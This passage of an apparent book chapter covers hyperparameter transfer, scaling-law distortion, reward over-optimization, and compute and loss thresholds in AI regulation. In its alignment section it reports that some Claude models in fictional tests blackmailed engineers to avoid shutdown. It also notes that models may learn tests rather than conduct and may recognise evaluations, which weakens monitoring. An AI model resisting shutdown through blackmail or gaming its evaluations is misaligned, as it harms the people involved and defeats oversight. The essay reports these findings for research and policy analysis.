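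*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced a way to convert hyperparameters between network sizes, using rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of deep learning theory and describes its core idea as keeping the signals and updates in every layer about the same size, however large the network is.

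In a hidden layer of width n, each output is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. With Adam, the usual update method, one step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the output moves by about n times the learning rate. Dividing the rate by n keeps this movement about the same at any width. The embedding layer looks up a list of numbers for each token and involves no such sum, so its rate should stay the same as the width changes.

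In practice, the engineers:

1. build a small proxy model with the same design as the large one;
2. train it at several learning rates and find the bottom of the U;
3. convert the best rate separately for each part of the large model, along with settings such as the size of the initial random parameters;
4. train the large model once.

In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Adobe did this for an image and video generator. Their proxy was 512 wide and 4 blocks deep, and their largest model was 2,048 wide and 32 blocks deep. Hidden layers that took the full width as input got a quarter of the proxy's learning rate, and they scaled each block's contribution down to an eighth because there were eight times as many blocks. Some parts of the network grew at other rates or not at all, so each part needed its own ratio.

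The original μP covered only width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) added rules for depth, batch size and length of training. Under these rules, the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples, and roughly halves when training runs for four times as many steps at the same batch size. The team tuned dozens of settings on a 50-million-parameter model, with separate values for different parts of the network, and transferred them to a 1.3-billion-parameter run that used about 420 times the compute. The large model trained 27% faster than one with a single set of values for the whole network.

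The proxy can be too small. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a 483-million-parameter model with the learning rate that was best for a 58-million-parameter one, it performed slightly worse than with its own best rate. With the best rate for a 136-million-parameter model, there was almost no difference. But the rates they tried were 1.7 to 3.3 times apart, so they could not have detected a smaller shift in the best rate.

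### What makes transfer succeed

For transfer to work, engineers must be able to predict the best learning rate, and any remaining error must have little effect on the loss. Kalra and Barkeshli measure both. Their predictability error is the average squared gap between the losses they observed and those given by a simple formula in width and learning rate. Their robustness exponent measures whether an error in the learning rate affects the loss more or less as models grow. They also check whether the conversion rules worsen the best achievable loss, since rules can transfer perfectly and still produce poor models.

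The robustness exponent follows from the square rule. As the width n grows, suppose that

- the loss still to be gained from more width shrinks as n^−α;
- the gap between the current best log learning rate and its final value shrinks as n^−β;
- the sharpness H changes as n^γ.

If the engineer's error is proportional to that remaining gap, the loss it adds scales as n^γ × n^−2β. Dividing this by the reduction in loss still available gives a ratio that scales as n^κ, where κ = α − 2β + γ. When κ is negative, these errors matter less in larger models. Kalra and Barkeshli measured κ = −2.64 for μP, so doubling the width cuts this ratio about sixfold.

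Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) had reached a similar condition in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. They proved that, when H stabilizes, tuning a small model and transferring the result beats tuning the large model directly on the same compute budget if β is more than half of α. They also built a toy network in which the best learning rate held steady up to a width of 8,192 and then shifted abruptly, even though they had used μP. Tests at smaller widths alone would not have revealed the shift.

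Kalra and Barkeshli trained language models with widths from 128 to 2,048. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and the standard rules. Both sets of rules were robust, but the predictability error was about three times larger under the standard rules because training was less stable. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Engineers had used μP successfully for years before anyone isolated the main source of its advantage. The theory behind μP assumes few training steps relative to the width, but real runs use many.

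But κ rose to about zero when Kalra and Barkeshli increased the training text in proportion to model size, as developers usually do, and used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Errors then no longer decreased as models grew. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) likewise describes longer training as a major challenge for transfer.

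Engineers often choose the learning rate for longer training runs by assuming that the best rate follows a straight line when plotted against data or model size on logarithmic scales. Yang and colleagues tested this on models with 22 million to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. The points curved upward, so at large scale the best rate was higher than the line predicted. They then used two shorter runs at each learning rate to try to predict the best rate for their largest model on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how much extra compute the model would have needed to make up for the error.

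| Length of the two shorter runs (billions of tokens) | Extra compute, ordinary learning rate | Extra compute, effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 5 and 12 | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| 5 and 15.6 | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 and 32.6 | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The effective learning rate is how much each training step changes the direction of the parameters. It depends on the ordinary rate and on the overall size of the parameters, which takes longer to settle when the ordinary rate is low. Long runs need low rates, so Yang and colleagues argue that a somewhat higher rate helps by shortening this settling period. When they fitted the effective rate instead, the line was nearly straight. The hypersphere experiments, which held the size of the parameters fixed, support this explanation. In those experiments, the best rate fell steadily in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the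 power −0.32. Predicting each point from the others gave an average error of 1.5%.

### Where the tolerance ends

The square rule holds only near the bottom of the U. According to Kalra and Barkeshli, loss rises gradually when the learning rate is too low but sharply when it is too high, because training becomes unstable. At a high enough rate the run diverges, meaning the loss shoots up and the model is useless. Mlodozeniec and colleagues mapped the boundary of stable training by varying the learning rates of different parts of a network, and found it irregular, with many sharp cliffs. The highest stable rate differed between parts by orders of magnitude and depended on the other parts' rates.

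An engineer who is unsure of the best rate should aim a little below the estimate. In the worked example, training at half the best rate raises the loss by about 0.01, but training at twice the best rate could ruin the whole run. The straight-line extrapolation that Yang and colleagues tested gives a rate that is too low, which is at least the safer error.

Errors can also grow as models get larger. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports a set of runs without the correction for depth, in which the best learning rate fell from 0.016 for a network with 8 layers to 0.008 for one with 24. Training at 0.020 instead of the best rate raised the loss by 0.023 with 8 layers and by 0.098 with 20. In a comparison of whole training methods, the version without transfer rules was competitive at medium sizes, but at the largest size it needed about 1.4 times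 as much compute as a standard method. The version with the rules needed less than two thirds as much compute as the standard method.

This kind of mistuning distorts scaling laws. Suppose four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would reach losses of 2.60, 2.40, 2.24 and 2.11 with good tuning. A developer trains the first three with a learning rate that suits only the smallest, and gets losses of 2.60, 2.42 and 2.32. A scaling law fitted to those points forecasts a loss of about 2.26 for the fourth model. If the developer or a rival tunes the fourth model well, its loss will be 2.11, much lower than the forecast.

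The distortion in real fits can be large. The hypersphere researchers fitted scaling laws to three training methods on the same data and got values of 0.85, 1.23 and 1.62 for E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. E is supposed to be a property of the text, so at least two of these values must be wrong. Ge and colleagues point out that a mistuned large model can do worse than a smaller one.

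Researchers can check whether their tuning is good enough for the comparison they want to make. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, compared an ordinary language model with three that reuse some of their layers, applying the hypersphere rules to all four. At the size where they tested it, using one shared learning rate raised each design's loss by less than 0.005. The designs that reused layers had losses 0.03 to 0.12 higher than the ordinary one, so mistuning at that size could not explain the difference.

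Poorly tuned hyperparameters waste compute in a single run, but across a series of runs they can also mislead anyone who uses the fitted curve to judge how capable the next model will be. That error matters more for safety than the wasted compute, and it is harder to notice because the curve may still look smooth.

### Settings chosen for safety

Developers also choose hyperparameters that affect how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If it learns this too well, it produces answers that score highly but people don't like. Developers call this over-optimization, and they usually try to limit it with a penalty on the KL divergence between the model and its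 starting version, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an experiment in which a "gold-standard" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the data for training an ordinary reward model, so the researchers could follow both the score that the model was learning to raise and the true reward. In reinforcement learning the true reward followed

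R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The true reward rises to a peak and then falls. At the peak the curve is flat, just like the bottom of the U. By this formula, a model that moves 10% beyond the best distance loses about 0.5% of the achievable improvement. One that goes twice the best distance loses 39%, while one that stops halfway loses only 15%. At 2.7 times the best distance the whole improvement is gone. A developer who is unsure where the peak is should therefore stop early.

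The formula also transfers in one respect, since larger and smaller models reached their peak true reward at about the same distance. Developers could set the penalty much as they set a learning rate if they could measure the true reward. Outside an experiment like this one, they can measure only the reward model's score, which can keep rising after the true reward has started to fall. In the experiment, the penalty raised that score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true reward.

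Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. When GPT-4's judgements served as the true reward, the same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

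Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested whether such settings transfer between models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these direct methods. They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and the strength of the pull towards the starting model. They tried nine of the combinations on all five models. The best of the nine for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter one. For each of the two largest models, the combination that had been best became the worst when they switched to a different set of preference data.

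Loss was also a poor guide. For the smallest model, the settings with the lowest loss on held-out preference data gave the worst chat performance. The choice of settings made a large difference at 4 billion parameters, where the best would beat the worst in about 85% of head-to-head comparisons, and the worst left the model weaker than before this stage of training. Short runs of the target model were a better guide. At 4 billion parameters, the settings that led after about 30% of training were also the best at the end.

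Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they measured chat quality and skills such as mathematics, not misbehaviour, so their results don't prove that safety settings transfer badly. But transfer failed even for chat quality, which developers can measure directly. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that a penalty chosen on a small model will prevent misbehaviour in a large one.

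Developers can use small models to set some data shares. *αTransfer* (2026) cites DoReMi, which used a 280-million-parameter model to choose the mix of pretraining text for an 8-billion-parameter one. The share of training data devoted to good conduct is harder to set this way, because the developer wants good behaviour in situations the data does not cover, and loss on data similar to the training data doesn't measure that.

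*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied which alignment training carries over to new situations. In earlier tests at Anthropic, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a newsletter account of the work, the behaviour came from pretraining, and the usual chat-based alignment data did not cover models that use tools to act on their own. Adding more of the same data would have raised the share of alignment data without filling that gap.

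When Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on cases resembling the test, the models did better on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the models were no longer the ones tempted to misbehave in the training data. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of the advice data achieved as much as 85 million tokens of data modelled on the test. If so, a forecast based only on the amount of alignment data could be wrong by a factor of nearly 30.

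Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Once models score perfectly, a developer can't use the test to choose between settings, or to tell whether a model has learned good conduct or has only learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues could tell the two kinds of training apart only because they had the separate audits. If a developer chooses settings by audit results, the audits become another score to over-optimize, so some tests have to be kept out of tuning.

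## Setting compute thresholds for oversight

Legislators can't test a compute threshold in advance as engineers can test a learning-rate rule on small models, because nobody has a collection of dangerous models to try it on. But a threshold also doesn't need to be as accurate, because it is a screening test for models that deserve a closer look. Legislators can set one without knowing what any particular model will be able to do, as long as compute ranks models by danger well enough that few dangerous ones fall below the threshold.

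### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose developers train 200 sizeable models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous, meaning that each would do $1 billion of harm on average if nobody intervened. Twelve of the 200 use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and 6 of those are dangerous. Another 48 use between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, including 3 dangerous ones. The remaining 140 use less, and only 1 is dangerous. (All these numbers are invented.)

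A threshold of 10²⁶ produces 4 missed cases (dangerous models below the threshold) and 6 false alarms (harmless models above it). Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ reduces missed cases to 1 but increases false alarms to 51.

Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what happens to the models above it. Suppose a report costs $100,000 and helps the regulator avert a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model. An audit costs $5 million and averts half the harm. A ban averts all of it but destroys $400 million of value. The loss from a false alarm is the cost of the measure. The loss from a missed case is the harm the measure would have averted, minus the cost of the measure. The table shows the total losses.

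| What the line triggers | Line at 10²⁶ | Line at 10²⁵ | No line, all 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $400 million | $105 million | $19 million |
| Audit | $2.0 billion | $750 million | $950 million |
| Ban | $4.8 billion | $21 billion | $76 billion |

The regulator should ask every developer for a report, audit models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and ban only those above 10²⁶ FLOP, if at all. Banning nothing would cost $6 billion, so even the best ban is only slightly better than no ban.

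The break-even rule gives the same answer. A report is worth requiring from a group of models if more than 0.1% of them are dangerous, an audit if more than 1% are, and a ban if more than 40% are. In the example, the shares are 50% among the largest models, about 6% in the middle group and 0.7% among the smallest. The regulator could have overestimated the danger of the smallest models sevenfold, and reports from their developers would still be worth requiring. A ban leaves much less room for error. If 4 of the 12 largest models were dangerous instead of 6, banning all 12 would do more harm than good.

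A regulator can justify a heavy consequence more easily if it can be undone. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept precautions based on compute alone, provided developers can later drop any that prove unnecessary. They don't think compute should generally determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

### The lines in current law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main legal thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's training compute. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

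In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The government revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

States kept using the order's compute threshold after the order ended. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's legislature used the same number in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. Some of the duties in these laws also depend on the developer's revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Under SB 53, according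 to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives the RAISE Act's deadline as 72 hours. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in response to objections.

None of these laws bans a model for exceeding the compute threshold, which is sensible because compute is such a rough measure. In the invented example, the lower threshold carried the lighter duty, but the EU attaches heavier duties to 10²⁵ FLOP than California does to 10²⁶. If reporting costs as little as the example assumes, California could lower its threshold and require reports from many more developers.

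The high threshold also limits the evidence that SB 53 can produce. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. But its duty to report incidents applies to developers of frontier models, so the state learns little about models below the threshold. Similarly, a hospital that follows up only the patients who test positive never finds out how many illnesses the test missed. SB 53 also does not cover some serious incidents at all. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI.

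California's legislators knowingly accepted some missed cases. In the bill's findings, published in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. In November 2026 the state government proposed going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Standards that apply to every company need no compute threshold, and an emergency is a much better reason to shut down a model than its training compute.

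### Why regulators use compute

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly because regulators can apply them early. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, when there is no model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate, and it rises with the cost of the run, so the rules fall mostly on companies that can afford to comply. A developer who trains with less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a less capable model.

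Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. An A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its top speed. To reach 10²⁵ operations, a developer would need over 5,000 of them for ten weeks, and more in practice because real runs are slower. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows roughly how many the customer used and for how long, without seeing the model.

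According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have so far all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Software can already recognise AI training on a cloud company's machines with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

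Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. The EU AI Act's recitals include post-training, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. But post-training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Counting the extra 1% therefore barely corrects a ranking of models by compute.

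Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that some of a model's abilities depend on how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but neglects what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that contain them.

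For screening, exceptions to the rule that more compute produces a more capable model matter less than changes in that relationship over time. Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher despite using a similar amount of compute, so compute can't rank two such models. But a regulator who wants to separate models that differ a hundredfold in compute can tolerate many such exceptions. A change in the relationship is worse because it can put a whole generation of dangerous models below the threshold at once. Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient training weakens the link between compute and capability, though they suggest this may happen gradually.

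### What compute should decide

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI propose using compute, capability and risk thresholds for separate purposes. Society, ideally through its regulators, first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. Analysts then trace how a model could contribute to that harm and look for the capability at which the risk would become too high. Reaching that capability triggers extra safeguards, as it already does in some companies' safety frameworks. Compute, which is a rougher measure but available earlier, only determines which models get this scrutiny.

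Compute comes first because people can estimate it before training, although tested capabilities are a better guide to danger. Heim and Koessler suggest later supplementing compute with the number of users, since a mediocre model can do a lot of damage if millions of people depend on it.

Under this arrangement, a regulator who is unsure where to set the threshold should set it low and keep the immediate consequences of crossing it light. If the threshold is too low, developers will lose some time and money, but capability tests will clear the harmless models. If it is too high, a dangerous model can go untested, and nothing later in the process will correct the mistake.

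David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked the low threshold in a bill that Anthropic wrote, which would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he also argued that the costs could give richer laboratories an advantage, and that the threshold is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models. The objection about costs is reasonable if the threshold triggers expensive duties, but weak if it triggers only a short report. Within days, the comparison with the leading models turned out to be questionable.

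### How the screen decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute needed today. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about 6. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, and will fall below 10²⁵ after some 15 months. A developer could then produce a model as dangerous as today's largest without reaching even the EU's threshold.

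*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. The same tenfold fall would take about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than 7 months at the fastest.

There is already good evidence of the decay. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, reports that Anthropic staff confirmed the figure includes post-training. Those models therefore fall below California's and New York's threshold for frontier models. Anthropic may still have duties in those states because of its largest models, but a smaller developer that matched the models below the threshold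 might have none.

The disclosure also weakens the case for leaving compute estimates to outsiders. Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the discussion, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and now thinks several of them used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips may come too late if smaller, unmonitored groups are enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and suspects that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

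Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation each time it answers, so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and pick the best. All the thresholds that Ansari surveys in *Beyond Training* leave out this inference-time computation. Ansari suggests that with it, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴. That reduction is about as large as two and a half years of efficiency gains at sixfold a year, and a developer can get it from a model that already exists. But Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities require a great deal of inference-time computation, only people with large groups of chips can reach them, and governments may already be monitoring those chips.

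### How long a fixed line can last

A regulator can make a compute threshold last longer by setting it below the level that looks dangerous today. Suppose a dangerous model now takes at least 10²⁷ FLOP to produce, and the regulator expects sixfold gains each year and adds a tenfold safety margin to allow for error.

| Years the line must last | Expected fall in compute needed | Line with tenfold margin | Fastest yearly gain it can withstand |
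|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 60 times |
| 2 | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 times |
| 5 | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 9.5 times |

If a compute threshold is meant to last one year, the forecast of efficiency gains can be too low by a factor of 10 without a dangerous model falling below the threshold. Every estimate in the range that Barnett cites meets this requirement. A two-year threshold requires a forecast within a factor of about 3, which rules out the fastest of those estimates. A five-year threshold requires one within a factor of 1.6, because the error compounds each year. If the margin is twofold instead of tenfold, the forecast must be within a factor of 2 for one year, 1.4 for two years and 1.15 for five. Nobody can currently forecast efficiency gains over five years to within 15%, or even 60%.

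The five-year line would also be far too low. Seventy A100 chips running at full speed could reach it in about a week, and Chinchilla used over 40 times as much compute in 2022. Sacks's complaint about small companies would be justified at that level. If gains were threefold a year, the line would also be 320 times lower than necessary.

All of this assumes a steady rate, which may not hold. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Larger training runs may explain part of the speedup, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency. But anyone who extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the pace of progress.

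A compute threshold also stays useful for longer if training efficiency improves more slowly. Barnett describes an international agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, monitor chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. A ban needs such measures much more than a reporting requirement does, because a ban is meant to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. Enforcing limits on research would be difficult, and Barnett expects it to become much harder if AI systems can do the research themselves.

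Revising the threshold regularly is easier, because a regulator who resets it every year can start from current measurements, and last year's error doesn't compound. But the regulator has to decide what the threshold should track. Heim and Koessler report that the compute of large training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A regulator who wanted to keep covering only the very largest models would therefore have to multiply the threshold by four each year, while one who wanted to cover models above a fixed level of danger would have to divide it by six. After two years, the first threshold would be 576 times the second. Much of the argument over whether 10²⁵ is too low is about which of these to track, and a threshold meant to screen for danger should track danger. A regulator could still have legitimate reasons to raise such a threshold, for instance if models just above it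 prove harmless or society gets better at withstanding attacks.

Existing laws set only loose rules for revising thresholds. The EU AI Act allows changes to its threshold but gives no formula for them, and Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would still have to pass an amendment. If that takes a year, the threshold will rest on data up to two years old by the time the next amendment replaces it, so the state needs a forecast that is accurate enough for two years even though it reviews the threshold annually.

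## Setting limits on pretraining loss

A compute threshold weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. A limit on pretraining loss would not weaken this way, because it would apply to any model that reached a given loss, however little compute it used. Loss is also the quantity that engineers predict best. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that rival developers use loss to agree on when to hold back. Such a limit could slow progress even if nobody knew which loss is dangerous. To keep models safe, developers would also have to know what a model with a given loss can do, and nobody has yet been able to predict that.

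### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a network to compress a very large amount of data, which is equivalent to predicting it. A program that gives the next token a probability of one half can store it in one bit, while a program that gives it one eighth needs three, so better predictors make smaller files. In Pachocki's view, developers' other techniques mostly make use of intelligence that this training has already produced. If so, loss measures progress in the training that produces most of a model's intelligence, even when AI systems do much of the development work.

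The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. OpenAI's published figures start with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which had a loss of about 0.99 on code kept out of training. Models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks the pretraining advances needed could come as early as 2027.

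The typical probability of the correct token is 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% at a loss of 0.76, and about 50% in the loss window that Pachocki expects to matter next. A rise from 37% to 47% gives no reason to expect that a chatbot will start proving new theorems.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects today's main auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. Developers should therefore also agree, by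 the time they first use such models, on how to evaluate them.

The proposal is an outline, with no agreed limit and nobody to enforce one. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Pachocki also concedes four difficulties. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any test result that people can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

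The floor is the term E in the scaling law, the loss that no amount of training can remove. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has eliminated 38% of the removable loss. If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement has eliminated only 13%. Developers can't tell which floor is closer to the true one, so they don't know whether another 0.06 reduction would be a large improvement.

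### Predicting loss by date

A scaling law predicts the loss of a training run when engineers know the model's size, its data and the training method. It can't predict when a company will find a better method or pay for a much larger run. Forecasting the loss of next year's models is therefore much harder than forecasting that of a run about to start.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted loss against release date for OpenAI's 13 models, writing for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company with a model at 0.76 would need nearly three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

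The size of the change depends on how METR fits the trend. According to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten times the earlier rate.

Some of the bend might not be real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. A small test set would more likely scatter the points than produce a sustained fall. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the earlier part of the curve may look flatter than it should, but a change in 2024 can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

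A more serious possibility is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at anything else. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages and miscellaneous text for a set of models with published parameters. The three losses correlated strongly, which is reassuring, although OpenAI's models may differ.

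Anthropic's loss curve is better evidence. Kaplan published it on December 4 in response to Pachocki, and it was measured on different code. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which may explain part of the difference. Two companies with separate test sets are unlikely to have produced the same artefact, so some of the acceleration is probably real.

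This pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, in a model code-named Spud that appeared around March 2026. If so, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects catching up, and extrapolating from it would be as big a mistake as extrapolating from the flat part was. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether OpenAI had found better methods or had mainly used more compute.

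### The same loss with different abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, developers would still have to predict what the model can do. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but Mowshowitz points out that the two models had similar losses. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

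The same was true of GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan's reply also gives figures for o1, an earlier reasoning model. According to The Rupture Brief, o1 matched GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 but scored 15.5 points higher on a capability index. The best models have been gaining 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the two indexes use the same scale, o1 was about eleven months of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4o despite having the same loss.

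Since February 2026 the mismatch has reversed. Loss has fallen much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a matching change. In a December 5 note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ in how well they use many tokens to reach an answer, as well as in how well they predict each token. A model that gets better at using many tokens can gain on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. They offer this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

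Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted their losses for differences in tokenizers and fitted

capability index = a − b × loss + c × time

where a, b and c are constants. The formula explained 90% of the variation in the index. At a fixed loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models with published parameters were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss.

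An average score is also a poor guide to which abilities a model will have. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could mark mathematical discovery at 0.76 only after it had happened. Pachocki admits that he does not know what new capabilities will appear in the next window, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

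Chan's prediction evaluations could show whether anyone can make such forecasts, if developers took part in them before training a model they expect to reach 0.70. Until someone has a good record of making such forecasts, a forecast of loss should not count as a forecast of anything else.

### A limit that slows progress

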